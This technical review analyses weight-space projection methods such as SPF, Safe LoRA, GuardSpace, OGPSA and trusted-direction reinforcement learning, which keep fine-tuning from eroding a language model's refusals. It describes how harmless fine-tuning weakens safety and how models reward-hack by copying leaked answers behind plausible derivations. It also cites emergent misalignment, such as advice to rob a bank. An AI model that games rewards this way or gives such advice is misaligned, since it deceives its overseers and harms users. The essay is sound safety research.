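Projection methods protect a behaviour the model already has, usually refusing harmful requests, whereas subtracting an adapter removes a trait that the developer has already isolated. A projection method estimates which changes to the weights would weaken refusals and removes them from the fine-tuning updates. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems, and its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 7.6% after five passes through the data and to 14.5% after twenty.

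### The projection

Let the columns of U be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the safety-relevant subspace. For a task gradient g, the projected gradient is

g' = g − UUᵀg

Uᵀg measures how far g extends along each protected direction, and multiplying by U turns those measurements back into a vector. Subtracting that vector leaves only the part of g perpendicular to the subspace.

Suppose a model has two weights. The safety loss, which measures how badly the model predicts refusals, has gradient (1, 0), and the task loss has gradient g = (−3, 4). An ordinary step on the task loss with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηg = η(3, −4). The first weight grows by 3η, so the safety loss rises by about 3η. The two gradients conflict because their inner product, −3, is negative.

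Here U is the single column (1, 0), so projection leaves (0, 4). The new step, η(0, −4), does not change the safety loss to first order, that is, when the step is small enough to ignore changes in the gradient along the way. The step is 80% as long as before (4η instead of 5η), but the first-order fall in the task loss is only 64% as large (16η instead of 25η).

Suppose the next batch has the task gradient (3, 4), and following it would lower both the task loss and the safety loss. Always projecting would reduce the gradient to (0, 4) and lose the improvement in safety, while projecting only when the task and safety gradients conflict would leave it unchanged.

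Over the two batches, ordinary training moves the first weight up by 3η and then back down. If the developer always projects, the weight never moves. If the developer projects only on conflict, the weight ends 3η below where it started and the safety loss falls by 3η. The conflict-only rule blocks the steps that weaken refusals and lets through the ones that strengthen them, so a model trained this way can end up refusing more than it did at the start.

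A developer can also wait until training is over and project the total change in the weights. The total here is η(0, −8), which doesn't show the conflict in the first batch. Another drawback is that training fitted the rest of the update to work with the part the developer now removes. When the developer projects during training, later steps can compensate for what is missing. But projecting afterwards takes little compute, and the developer can try several strengths on the same finished model.

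### Finding the subspace from refusals

Zhang and colleagues estimated their subspace from gradients. They computed the gradient of the loss on refusals and compared it with gradients from maths and coding data, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then applied singular value decomposition to the gradient for each weight matrix, splitting it into perpendicular directions ordered by strength.

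The safety gradients were concentrated in a few directions. In Llama, the ten strongest directions accounted for 85% of the safety gradient's squared size, compared with 45% for maths and 35% for code. In Qwen, the figures were 90% for safety, 32% for maths and 40% for code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on a small set of directions, which a developer can protect without restricting much else.

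Some of this concentration may arise simply because refusals are short and resemble one another, while solutions to maths problems are long and varied. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one terms, one per token, so the gradient from a thirty-token exchange has rank at most thirty, whatever the exchange is about. To show that safety itself is low-rank, one would have to compare refusals with equally short and repetitive answers on another subject.

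The evidence that fine-tuning gradients conflict with the safety gradient is strong for harmful data and weaker for harmless data. Gradients from harmful answers strongly opposed the safety gradient throughout training. For maths and code, the cosine between the two gradients fluctuated around zero and was often negative. Zhang and colleagues describe these benign gradients as mostly opposed to safety, though some batches reinforce it.

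The third finding means the method needs little computation. The main directions of a gradient from one refusal overlapped by more than 0.8 (on a scale where 1 is complete overlap) with those from a whole batch. In the single example used, a user asks how to bypass safety checks and an assistant declines to help.

### Safety-preserving fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues turned these findings into an algorithm, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF). At each training step, it does the following:

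1. Compute the task gradient from a batch of the user's data, and the safety gradient from the one refusal.
2. Take the inner product of the two gradients over all the weights. If it is zero or positive, use the task gradient unchanged.
3. If it is negative, find the k strongest output directions of the safety gradient in each weight matrix, and remove them from the task gradient of that matrix with the formula above.

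SPF tests for conflict with safety across the whole model but applies the projection to each matrix separately. When the overall gradients conflict, it also projects matrices whose own gradients agree with safety. When the overall gradients agree, it leaves conflicts in individual matrices uncorrected.

The projection also removes more than the safety gradient. SPF prevents updates from changing a weight matrix's output along the k protected directions for any input, including inputs unrelated to refusals. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and k = 10, a gradient in a random direction would lose only 10/4,096, or 0.24%, of its squared size. Zhang and colleagues use this argument to show that SPF barely slows learning. The argument assumes that task gradients are unrelated to the safety subspace, which fits poorly with the finding that the two often conflict.

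For the safety loss, they prove that one projected step of size η raises it by at most

(Lₛη²/2) · ‖g'‖²

where Lₛ limits how quickly the safety gradient can change. The term in η is gone, and only a smaller one in η² remains. Over a whole training run, though, these small increases can add up, and the bound on their total grows with the number of steps. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that curvature can even steer updates that began as orthogonal back into safety-sensitive directions. The bound also assumes that the step is exactly perpendicular to the safety gradient. With k = 10, about 15% of the safety gradient's squared size in Llama lies outside the protected directions, so some first-order conflict can remain. And the proof is for plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, whose rescaled steps can tilt a projected update back towards the subspace.

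### What SPF preserved

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each model for five passes over one of three datasets: 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, about 7,500 maths problems, or a large set of database queries. They then sent each fine-tuned model harmful requests and used a classifier to judge the replies. The table gives the percentage of these requests that the model answered harmfully, followed by its score on the task it was trained for.

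| Data and model | Harmful, before | Harmful, ordinary training | Harmful, SPF | Task, before | Task, ordinary training | Task, SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, Llama | 1.5 | 95.5 | 1.9 | – | – | – |
| Harmful, Mistral | 23.6 | 98.5 | 24.0 | – | – | – |
| Harmful, Qwen | 12.1 | 98.8 | 12.4 | – | – | – |
| Maths, Llama | 1.5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 76.7 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| Maths, Mistral | 23.6 | 29.4 | 1.8 | 28.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
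| Maths, Qwen | 12.1 | 14.5 | 0.3 | 70.6 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| Queries, Llama | 1.5 | 28.5 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 98.3 | 98.0 |
| Queries, Mistral | 23.6 | 34.5 | 4.2 | 12.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| Queries, Qwen | 12.1 | 21.8 | 1.5 | 78.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

SPF kept nearly all of the gain on the tasks. For Llama trained on harmful data, it lowered GPT-4's rating of the harmfulness of replies from 4.82 to 1.09 on a scale of 1 to 5. The harmful dataset is a short test, however, because five passes over 100 examples in batches of 64 amount to about ten updates.

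A longer test mixed the maths problems with the harmful examples. After ordinary training, Llama answered 97.4% of harmful requests and scored 84.9 on maths, while after SPF it answered none and scored 84.7. Computing the extra gradient and the projection raised training time from 1.26 to 1.61 GPU hours.

The pattern in the table fits the ratchet. Gradients from harmful answers nearly always conflict with safety, so SPF projects nearly every step and the model's rate barely changes (from 23.6% to 24.0% for Mistral). On maths, where many batches have gradients that agree with the safety gradient, Mistral's rate fell from 23.6% to 1.8%. Zhang and colleagues give the same reason for the improvement. SPF on harmless data is therefore partly refusal training, and some of its success comes from adding safety. The task scores don't show whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests that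 sound dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues report that harmful answers became rarer the longer a model trained with SPF, and approached zero on all three datasets. Under DeepAlign, the best of four earlier defences in this test, Llama's rate of harmful answers on the harmful dataset rose from 4.6% after five passes to 26.4% after twenty. The ratchet doesn't fully explain SPF's results, because it is unclear why a model would become safer as it trains on more harmful answers when those gradients seldom agree with the safety gradient.

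The results also depend on k, the number of protected directions. With k = 10, SPF already suppressed almost all harmful answers on the mixed data, but with k = 100 the maths score fell noticeably. Removing 100 of 4,096 directions would reduce a random gradient's squared size by only 2.4%. The drop in the maths score therefore suggests that maths gradients overlap with the protected directions more than random gradients would, so these directions probably aren't used only for safety.

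Zhang and colleagues also varied the refusal that defines the subspace. A refusal to explain how to crack a Wi-Fi password protected well against other requests for illegal activity but didn't always protect against other kinds of harm. Refusals of vaguer requests protected across categories, about as well as an average over 64 examples did. The comparison covers only refusals, so an unrelated text would be a useful control, as the vampire vector was for gradient routing.

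### Safe LoRA and the difference between two models

An older way to find the subspace needs no gradients and no safety data. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, took the difference between an aligned model and an unaligned one, such as the chat and base versions of Llama 2:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

The method computes V separately for each adapted weight matrix. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, it projects the update ΔW onto the directions in V, but only in layers where the projected and original updates point in sufficiently different directions. The developer sets the similarity threshold, τ, and a higher τ changes more layers. Llama-2-7B-Chat needed projection in about 11% of its layers and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in up to 35%.

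Safe LoRA thus keeps only changes in the directions that matter for safety, whereas SPF forbids those changes. The two ideas are compatible only because they define the subspace differently. SPF uses the directions in which a small change would most affect refusals, while Safe LoRA uses those in which alignment training moved the model. Hsu and colleagues assume that further movement within Safe LoRA's subspace is safe, but the projection would also allow a step backwards along V, which would undo alignment.

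The mathematics of Safe LoRA raises a further doubt. The standard projection onto the columns of V is

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

If V is square and invertible, this product is the identity matrix, so multiplying by it changes nothing. The attention matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama 2 are square, and V, as the difference between two fully trained models, will usually be invertible. Hsu and colleagues still reported a low harm score with this formula, 1.18 on a scale from 1 to 5, after training on 100 harmful examples. Perhaps V was close enough to singular for rounding errors to matter.

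Their default is a faster approximation:

C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. C is not a true projection. It multiplies the part of the update along each output direction of V by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is V's strength in that direction. Averaged over all n output directions, this factor is ‖V‖/n. For a matrix with 4,096 rows, the average factor is below 1 unless ‖V‖ exceeds 4,096, which is far more than fine-tuning normally changes a matrix. Replacing ΔW with CΔW therefore probably shrinks most of the update, and shrinks it least in the directions that alignment training changed most. With this version, the harm score was 1.055, and the model's general chat ability was slightly better than with the exact formula.

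V also contains much besides safety, since the chat model differs from the base model in following instructions, holding a conversation and speaking consistently as a helpful assistant. If a model has something like a default character, V should include part of it. Safe LoRA could therefore be preserving a character, even though the method doesn't use a description of one.

*CSULoRA* (2026) also compares two models but uses a softer projection. It leaves the part of the update inside the estimated subspace unchanged and weakens the rest by varying amounts instead of discarding it. It estimates the subspace for each matrix's inputs as well as its outputs.

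### Protecting what the model does with harmful inputs

A developer can protect the inputs of a layer instead of its outputs. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) introduces GuardSpace, which restricts an adapter so that the layer responds to harmful prompts exactly as it did before. Suppose harmful prompts produce the activation h = (1, 0) in some layer, and the adapter adds (−3, 4) · h to one of the layer's outputs, which changes that output by −3. Projecting the adapter's weights to (0, 4) reduces this change to 0. An ordinary prompt with the activation (0.6, 0.8) still receives a change of 3.2, so the adapter can still learn its task.

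GuardSpace projects the adapter's updates into the null space of activations from harmful prompts, which is the set of weight changes that have no effect on those inputs. If the adapter in every layer adds nothing to these activations, each layer passes the original activations on to the next, and the final answer stays the same however long training lasts. Unlike SPF's guarantee, this one does not depend on small steps, but in practice it covers only prompts whose activations lie within the protected directions. GuardSpace also begins training with the adapter's capacity in directions that seem irrelevant to safety, but the projection provides most of the protection. In tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT, harmfulness stayed low even when up to 20% of the training data were unsafe.

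Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) take a related approach, WSR-Tune, in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*. They argue that safety is spread over so many weights that freezing the most important ones is not enough. Suppose that refusal depends on two weights only through the sum 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂. Training can still change this sum through w₁ if the developer freezes only w₂. The developer can instead rotate the coordinates so that the sum becomes a single coordinate, then freeze that coordinate. This fully protects refusal and leaves the perpendicular combination free to train.

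To choose the rotation, Kim and colleagues run the model on harmful prompts paired with refusals and collect the activations entering each layer. The main directions of these activations form the columns of a matrix U, and the weights in the new coordinates are W̃ = WU. They then compute how strongly the loss on refusals depends on each entry of W̃, freeze the top 10%, and train the rest. Freezing every entry in the first few columns of W̃ would give the same protection as a null-space projection. WSR-Tune freezes individual entries, so it can protect one output's response to a harmful input while letting another output's response change.

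The first comparison strongly favours the rotation. After fine-tuning a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, harmful requests succeeded 53.8% of the time, averaged across direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get round refusals). Freezing half of the original weights lowered this to 18.4%, while freezing only 10% of the rotated weights lowered it to 14.7%.

A closer comparison shows a smaller benefit from the rotation. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary fine-tuning on maths gave a success rate of 20.8% and a maths score of 41.2%. Freezing the weights with the most influence on refusals, without the rotation, brought these to 9.2% and 40.4%. Adding the rotation brought them to 6.9% and 39.0%. Most of the protection therefore came from choosing which weights to freeze, while the rotation made the model slightly safer and slightly worse at maths.

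Kim and colleagues compared WSR-Tune with eight other defences on several models. It had the best overall balance of safety and task accuracy by their measure, which weights a percentage point of each equally. Its lead was wide on Llama-2-7B-Chat and narrow on some newer models, where ordinary fine-tuning did less damage. The eight other defences did not include SPF, GuardSpace or Safe LoRA.

### Refusal and character

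Nearly all of these results measure how a model responds to harmful requests. Kim and colleagues count an attack as successful if the reply doesn't begin with one of a list of refusal phrases, though they found a similar trade-off when another language model judged the replies. Hsu and colleagues also use refusal keywords for one of their measures. Zhang and colleagues use a classifier that judges the content of the replies, but they too test only harmful requests.

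Tests for emergent misalignment use harmless questions. When asked how to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice recommended robbing a bank. No safety policy requires a model to refuse that question, so a model could decline every request for bomb-making instructions and still give that advice.

The methods also differ in how likely they are to cover such questions. GuardSpace fixes the model's response to activations from harmful prompts. A question about making money presumably produces other activations, and the adapter can freely change the model's response to those. SPF protects output directions on all inputs, so it could prevent the bad advice, but only if misaligned advice and weakened refusals involve the same output directions.

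### Safe LoRA against emergent misalignment

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) directly tested a projection method in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on subtly harmful advice about law, medicine and security, then applied the faster version of Safe LoRA, using the difference between Qwen's base and instruction-tuned models as V.

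The researchers measured how often the model gave misaligned answers to general questions and to questions from the field it was trained on. They wanted the first rate to fall and the second to stay high. Bad medical advice is harmful too, but a fall in both rates could just mean that the model learned less. The table gives both rates as percentages. Before training, the model gave misaligned answers to 0.08% of the general questions.

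| Training data | General, no defence | General, τ = 0.3 | General, τ = 0.5 | In-field, no defence | In-field, τ = 0.3 | In-field, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 51.6 | 33.7 | 22.3 |
| Law | 25.3 | 19.7 | 2.7 | 22.7 | 9.6 | 0.7 |
| Medicine | 19.8 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 51.7 | 33.1 | 3.5 |
| Security | 26.3 | 15.6 | 2.6 | 16.8 | 5.6 | 4.1 |

At τ = 0.3, the setting the researchers chose for their main comparison, Safe LoRA reduced broad misalignment by 45% and the narrow behaviour by 49%, averaging the relative changes over the four datasets, so it was not selective. Broad misalignment fell much further than the narrow behaviour only with the medical data. At τ = 0.5, Safe LoRA nearly eliminated broad misalignment but also removed most of what the model had learned from the legal and medical data. Code was the exception, where the model kept over two-fifths of the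 narrow behaviour and almost none of the broad misalignment.

This is roughly what we would expect if Safe LoRA mainly shrinks the update, since a smaller update carries less of everything the model learned, whether narrow or broad. The answers also became more coherent as τ rose, as they would if the model were returning to its original state. Harmless learning survived better, though. At τ = 0.3, the model handled questions in Faroese and most arithmetic tasks with swapped symbol meanings about as well as it did after ordinary fine-tuning. Either a smaller update is enough for these tasks, or Safe LoRA preferentially removes harmful changes.

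Kaczér and colleagues got better results without a safety subspace, by mixing in harmless general chat examples equal to 5% of the training data. Broad misalignment fell by 87% on average, and the narrow behaviour stayed almost intact. However, the model gave more incoherent answers to general questions after training on the security data. The researchers tested Safe LoRA on only one model with a single random seed, so small differences between datasets may not replicate.

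This test of Safe LoRA still seems to be the only published one that uses a safety-relevant subspace against emergent misalignment. Later work has turned to persona subspaces, and in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), projecting one out of the weight gradients did not reduce misalignment. Neither result shows how SPF would perform, because SPF derives its subspace from refusals and updates it at every step. Testing SPF would require little more than a dataset of insecure code. Because SPF uses a single safety example, it would also be easy and informative to replace the refusal with an honest, sensible answer to the question about making money, so that the projection protects good advice instead. If only this second version stopped the misalignment from spreading, the protected directions would have to represent something broader than refusal.

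## Orthogonal-gradient constraints in safety training and reinforcement learning

SPF and related methods project fine-tuning updates to protect refusals. Projection was used earlier in continual learning, where a network learns tasks in sequence and tends to overwrite the earlier ones. Researchers have since used it to keep safety training from damaging a model's general abilities, and to keep reinforcement learning close to the path of a clean training run. Both uses limit a side effect of training without describing it, and a mechanical substitute for a persona intervention would have to do the same.

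### Orthogonal gradient descent

*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that protects an old task by preserving the network's outputs on it. After training on task A, the method computes the gradient of the network's score for the correct answer on each of a sample of A's examples. A small step perpendicular to one of these gradients leaves that example's score unchanged to first order. The method makes the gradients perpendicular to one another, stores the resulting vectors, and removes the component along these vectors from every task B gradient.

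They store gradients of the score f, not of the loss L, because the chain rule gives

∇L = L'(f) · ∇f

Once the network predicts an example well, L'(f) is close to 0, so the loss gradient is too, even though the network could still forget the example. An average of loss gradients therefore mostly reflects the examples the network predicts badly.

The tests used small networks and images of handwritten digits. In one test, the network learned five tasks in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. It then classified 79.5% of the first task's digits correctly, compared with 60.6% after ordinary training and 93.2% for a network that kept training on all the earlier data. The stored gradients are accurate only near the weights at which the researchers computed them, so high learning rates weakened the protection. The protection also failed when the tasks were very different, such as classifying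 upright digits and digits rotated by more than 90 degrees. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) avoids the need for small steps by storing the main directions of each layer's inputs, much as GuardSpace later did for harmful prompts.

### Safety training as the new task

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reverse the aim of SPF by protecting general ability while a model learns to refuse. Safety training often makes models worse at other tasks, an effect known as the alignment tax. The researchers attribute part of this effect to safety gradients that overlap with directions the model's other abilities depend on.

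OGPSA takes its reference directions from two small datasets, one of 200 helpful answers to general requests and one of 200 truthful answers to factual questions. It computes the loss gradient for each dataset over all the model's weights, makes the two gradients perpendicular, and removes the components along both from every safety gradient. The projected gradient lowers the safety loss faster than any other direction that leaves both reference losses unchanged to first order. SPF projects only when two gradients conflict, whereas OGPSA always projects, so it also removes the parts of updates that would have improved the reference tasks.

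In a model with 7 billion weights, OGPSA removes two directions from a safety gradient that has 7 billion dimensions. A safety gradient unrelated to helpfulness or truthfulness would lose almost nothing, so the method can matter only if the safety gradient overlaps with the helpfulness and truthfulness gradients far more than it would by chance.

The reference directions change as the weights move, so Sun and colleagues recompute them every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning and every 5 steps in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer (here a refusal) over another. With 10,000 safety examples in batches of 128, this gives about 8 estimates over three passes of supervised training and 16 over one pass of DPO. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 3.33% before training and 1.57% after ordinary DPO. Recomputing the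 directions every 5 steps kept the score at 3.35%. Computing them only once, at the start of a run of fewer than 80 steps, gave 1.50%, no better than leaving out the projection.

The main experiment applied supervised fine-tuning and then DPO to two models. The table gives plain averages over four safety benchmarks and six benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following, helpfulness and robustness. Higher scores are better.

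| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, safety | Llama-3.1-8B, ability | Qwen2.5-7B, safety | Qwen2.5-7B, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 49.3 | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| Ordinary | 79.7 | 43.1 | 88.4 | 51.8 |
| 10,000 general examples mixed in | 69.2 | 48.0 | 73.7 | 54.1 |
| Weights averaged with the original | 72.7 | 48.2 | 77.6 | 54.5 |
| LoRA | 80.1 | 32.8 | 89.2 | 42.9 |
| OGPSA | 80.0 | 47.9 | 87.8 | 55.0 |

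OGPSA recovered nearly two-thirds of the lost ability in Qwen and over three-quarters in Llama, with almost no loss of safety. Mixing in general data and averaging the weights preserved about as much ability but lost much of the safety gained in training. In a timed supervised run, OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary training and just over 4 hours with general data mixed in.

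Sun and colleagues' headline figures make the benefit look larger. They report that the average gain over the untrained model rises from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. These are averages of relative changes, so a benchmark on which the original model scores only 2% or 3% can dominate them. SimpleQA alone accounts for about 7.5 of Qwen's 8.8 extra points. For Llama, it contributes 15.8 points, more than the whole 13.2-point increase, because the other benchmarks together got slightly worse by this measure. The researchers advise reading the individual scores alongside the average. They report no error bars, and their safety benchmarks, like the tests of SPF, do not measure whether the model refuses harmless requests.

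It is also unclear what the reference directions protect. Sun and colleagues argue that the directions should match the abilities a developer wants to keep, and some of their results support this. In supervised training on Qwen, ordinary training lowered the SimpleQA score to 0.79%. The score was 1.16% with the helpfulness direction alone and 3.70% with the truthfulness direction alone. But when they replaced both the helpfulness and truthfulness data with 200 grade-school maths problems, the score was still 3.44%, even though maths problems contain few of the facts needed for SimpleQA. Perhaps both the maths and the truthfulness data protect a habit of giving a definite answer, which refusal training would otherwise weaken.

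In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) pursue the same goal in reinforcement learning, using activations instead of gradients. They run 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, maths and code through the model, then allow only safety updates that leave each layer's response to these examples almost unchanged. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while the score on grade-school maths hardly changed (81.7 before, 82.0 after). Increasing the reference data from 500 to 2,000 examples preserved more of the model's general ability but made it less safe, because safety training had fewer directions left to use.

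### Measuring drift in reinforcement learning

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses projection in the opposite way, keeping a small set of trusted directions and discarding everything else. The method is based on how the weights were observed to move when a model begins to reward-hack.

For a weight matrix W, let ΔWₜ be the total change by training step t. Singular value decomposition splits it into

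ΔWₜ = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

where each vᵢ picks out a feature of the layer's input, uᵢ is the change in output that this feature now causes, and σᵢ is the strength of the connection. Deng and colleagues take the strongest output direction, u₁, at steps 20 and 80 and measure the cosine between the two. A value near 1 means that training kept going the same way. When they compare several directions at once, they use canonical correlations, which measure how closely two subspaces line up.

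In a clean run, the cosine averaged about 0.8 for nearly every type of weight matrix. In a run where the model learned to cheat, it was roughly 0.2 lower, and it sometimes fell below 0.1 in the worst layers. Comparing the five strongest directions gave the same pattern.

This evidence that drift causes reward hacking is weaker than it looks. Ordinary reinforcement learning on this task reached a training reward of nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps, so steps 20 and 80 probably fall on either side of the switch to cheating. A model that moved from one legitimate skill to another might show the same drop in the cosine, because the cosine detects a change in direction but not whether the change is bad.

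### Training only along trusted directions

To obtain trusted directions, Deng and colleagues first give the model a small number of supervised training steps on clean data. They decompose the resulting change in each weight matrix and keep its K strongest output directions. During reinforcement learning, they replace each gradient G with

G' = Σᵢ αᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀG, where αᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σ_K)

With K = 1, this is an exact projection onto a single direction. With more directions, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, so the formula also shrinks the component along each direction. If five directions were equally strong, each component would shrink to a fifth of its size.

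For a matrix with 2,048 rows and K = 1, the constraint would keep only 1/2,048 of the squared norm of a gradient in a random direction. OGPSA would leave such a gradient almost unchanged.

The test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and about 24,000 maths problems whose prompts gave away the answer. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of loophole in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, where the correct answer is disguised as a problem ID. A model can copy the answer and write a plausible derivation around it, so Deng and colleagues tracked both the reward during training and the true reward on problems without the loophole.

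Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the true reward peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and reached 0 after two. Gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware minimisation, two methods that smooth training, slowed the decline, but the reward still fell to 0. With trusted directions, the true reward after two passes was 0.514 for K = 1, 0.529 for K = 5 and 0.510 for K = 10.

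The training reward suggests that the method only delays cheating, although these scores suggest a lasting fix. With K = 1, the reward did not reach the level associated with cheating within 400 steps, but the runs with K = 5 and K = 10 stayed free of cheating only until about step 200. If the reported batch size counts sampled answers, one pass through the data takes about 95 steps, and the second pass ends near step 190. The good scores for K = 5 and K = 10 would then come from just before the models began to cheat. Deng and colleagues claim only that the method delays reward hacking, and they call the study preliminary.

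The projection might not prevent cheating because it restricts the output directions uᵢ but leaves the input features vᵢ free. Suppose u₁ makes the model state a particular number as its answer. Clean training connects u₁ to features of a finished calculation, and cheating connects it to features of the problem ID. The gradient for the cheat then has the form u₁v_IDᵀ, and since u₁u₁ᵀu₁ = u₁, the projection leaves it unchanged. Real cheating presumably also needs some output directions that the clean run did not use, which would explain the delay. A larger K allows more of those directions, and the models did begin to cheat earlier with K = 5 and K = 10 than with K = 1.

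Slower learning could also explain part of the delay. A control that projected onto random directions, or one that only lowered the learning rate, would show how much the choice of directions contributes. True reward peaked slightly higher in the constrained runs than in ordinary training (0.522 to 0.541), which is some evidence that the choice contributes something.

A developer with clean data could also just train on it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which uses the same number puzzle as the GRAFT experiments, removing every cheating example from the supervised data kept hacking near zero throughout later reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues did not compare their method with longer training on clean data.

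*BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports a similar delay for emergent misalignment. Discouraging a model from strengthening a fixed set of internal features reduced misalignment by up to 95%, but misalignment returned after prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers.

### Forbidding some directions or permitting only a few

| Method | What it protects | Reference data | What it cannot stop |
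|---|---|---|---|
| Farajtabar and colleagues | Outputs on earlier tasks | 200 gradients from each task | Forgetting after large steps or on very different tasks |
| Sun and colleagues | Loss on helpful and truthful answers | 400 ordinary examples, reused throughout | Damage to abilities unrelated to the examples |
| Niu and colleagues | Each layer's response to general text | 1,000 ordinary examples | Changed responses to text unlike the examples |
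| Deng and colleagues | The direction of a clean run | A short supervised run on clean data | Cheating that uses the same output directions |

OGPSA blocks a few directions and allows all others, so it doesn't prevent unforeseen harm unless that harm happens to overlap with the reference. Another approach is to allow only trusted directions. This could block a kind of cheating that nobody has described, because the developer only has to supply examples of honest work, not a monitor as in GRAFT. But it also blocks legitimate skills that the clean run did not require, so it is poorly suited to training meant to teach something new.

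In both designs, someone has to know which behaviour is wanted, because the gradients do not contain that information even when they separate good and bad behaviour well. Wang, Pham and colleagues, for example, detect cheating by computing a gradient for each of a model's answers, compressing it, and sorting the results into two clusters with a standard algorithm. On programming problems with a leaked answer, this identified cheating with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 80%, compared with about 10% for a language model that read the written reasoning. But the clustering does not show which cluster contains the cheating, so an expert, simulated in the experiments by a strong language model, has to inspect 16 answers from each.

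### Choosing a reference for emergent misalignment

Neither Sun and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues tested for emergent misalignment, so their results do not show whether such constraints can replace a persona intervention. OGPSA would be easy to adapt for this test, because it already protects truthful answers and lying about factual questions is one symptom of emergent misalignment. One could replace the safety data with insecure code, then check whether the model still lies and whether it still praises Nazis, a symptom the reference does not cover. If protecting truthfulness also prevented the other symptoms, lying and those symptoms would have to share directions in weight space, which would be expected from either a common character or a common mechanical cause. Success is far from certain, because gradient projection failed in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona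 Subspace*.

Using trusted directions is harder because the clean run would have to teach the model to write insecure code without making it malicious. The obvious candidate is the educational control, but the altered request in that dataset works much like an inoculation prompt. Directions taken from it would therefore carry the effect of a persona intervention into a method that isn't described as using one.

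Taking the directions from a training run on secure code avoids this difficulty, because nobody supplies a malicious character or an excuse for the bad code at any stage. If using those directions let a model learn to write insecure code without the misalignment spreading, that would favour the mechanical account, though not decisively, because training on secure code may also strengthen the character of a careful programmer.

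## Why orthogonal updates can still erode safety

Orthogonal projection is guaranteed to preserve the protected behaviour only when each step is small enough and the protected directions are the right ones. Real fine-tuning takes many steps of ordinary size, and the developer can only estimate the directions. Training can therefore move the model back along the directions the developer wanted to avoid. Those directions may also matter for much besides safety.

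### Curvature

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that curvature explains why harmless fine-tuning often weakens safety. If safety depends on 10 directions in a model with a billion weights, a random update has on average only a hundred-millionth of its squared length in those directions, so harmless fine-tuning should almost never weaken safety.

The researchers measure safety by the average log-probability of ideal responses, such as refusals. They assume that the aligned model already gives these responses with exactly the right probabilities, so a small change in the weights has no first-order effect on safety. A change Δθ then costs about

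½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how quickly the model's probabilities change along each direction in weight space. The argument also needs three conditions:

- F is large along a few sensitive directions and close to zero along the rest.
- At the start, the fine-tuning gradient g is almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions.
- As training moves the weights, g turns towards the sensitive directions. Formally, ‖F^½ P(∇g)g‖ ≥ γ for some γ above zero, where P projects onto the sensitive directions and ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss.

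With infinitely small steps, training for a time t moves the weights from θ* to

θ(t) = θ* − tg + ½t²(∇g)g + O(t³)

The term in t has almost no component along the sensitive directions, but the term in t² does have one. According to the main theorem, the movement along these directions, weighted by F^½, is at least γt²/2, apart from the small initial overlap and terms in t³. The loss of safety is half the square of this movement, so it grows in proportion to γ²t⁴.

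A model with two weights, x and y, shows how this happens. Let the safety loss be ½λy², so that only y matters, and let the fine-tuning loss be −x − axy. At the start, with both weights at 0, the fine-tuning gradient is (−1, 0), and the first step changes only x. But once x has grown to t, the gradient also has a component −at along y, which pushes y upwards. By time t, y has drifted by about ½at², and the safety loss is

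½λ(½at²)² = λa²t⁴/8

This matches the theorem with γ = a√λ. For a = λ = 1, the loss is 0.0000125 at t = 0.1 and 0.125 at t = 1, so ten times as much training does 10,000 times as much damage. If the gradient had pointed partly along y from the start, the damage would have grown only a hundredfold. A developer who tested the model now and then might see no change for a long time, followed by an apparently sudden collapse. (The formula keeps only the leading term. Following this fine-tuning loss exactly gives 0.147 at t = 1.)

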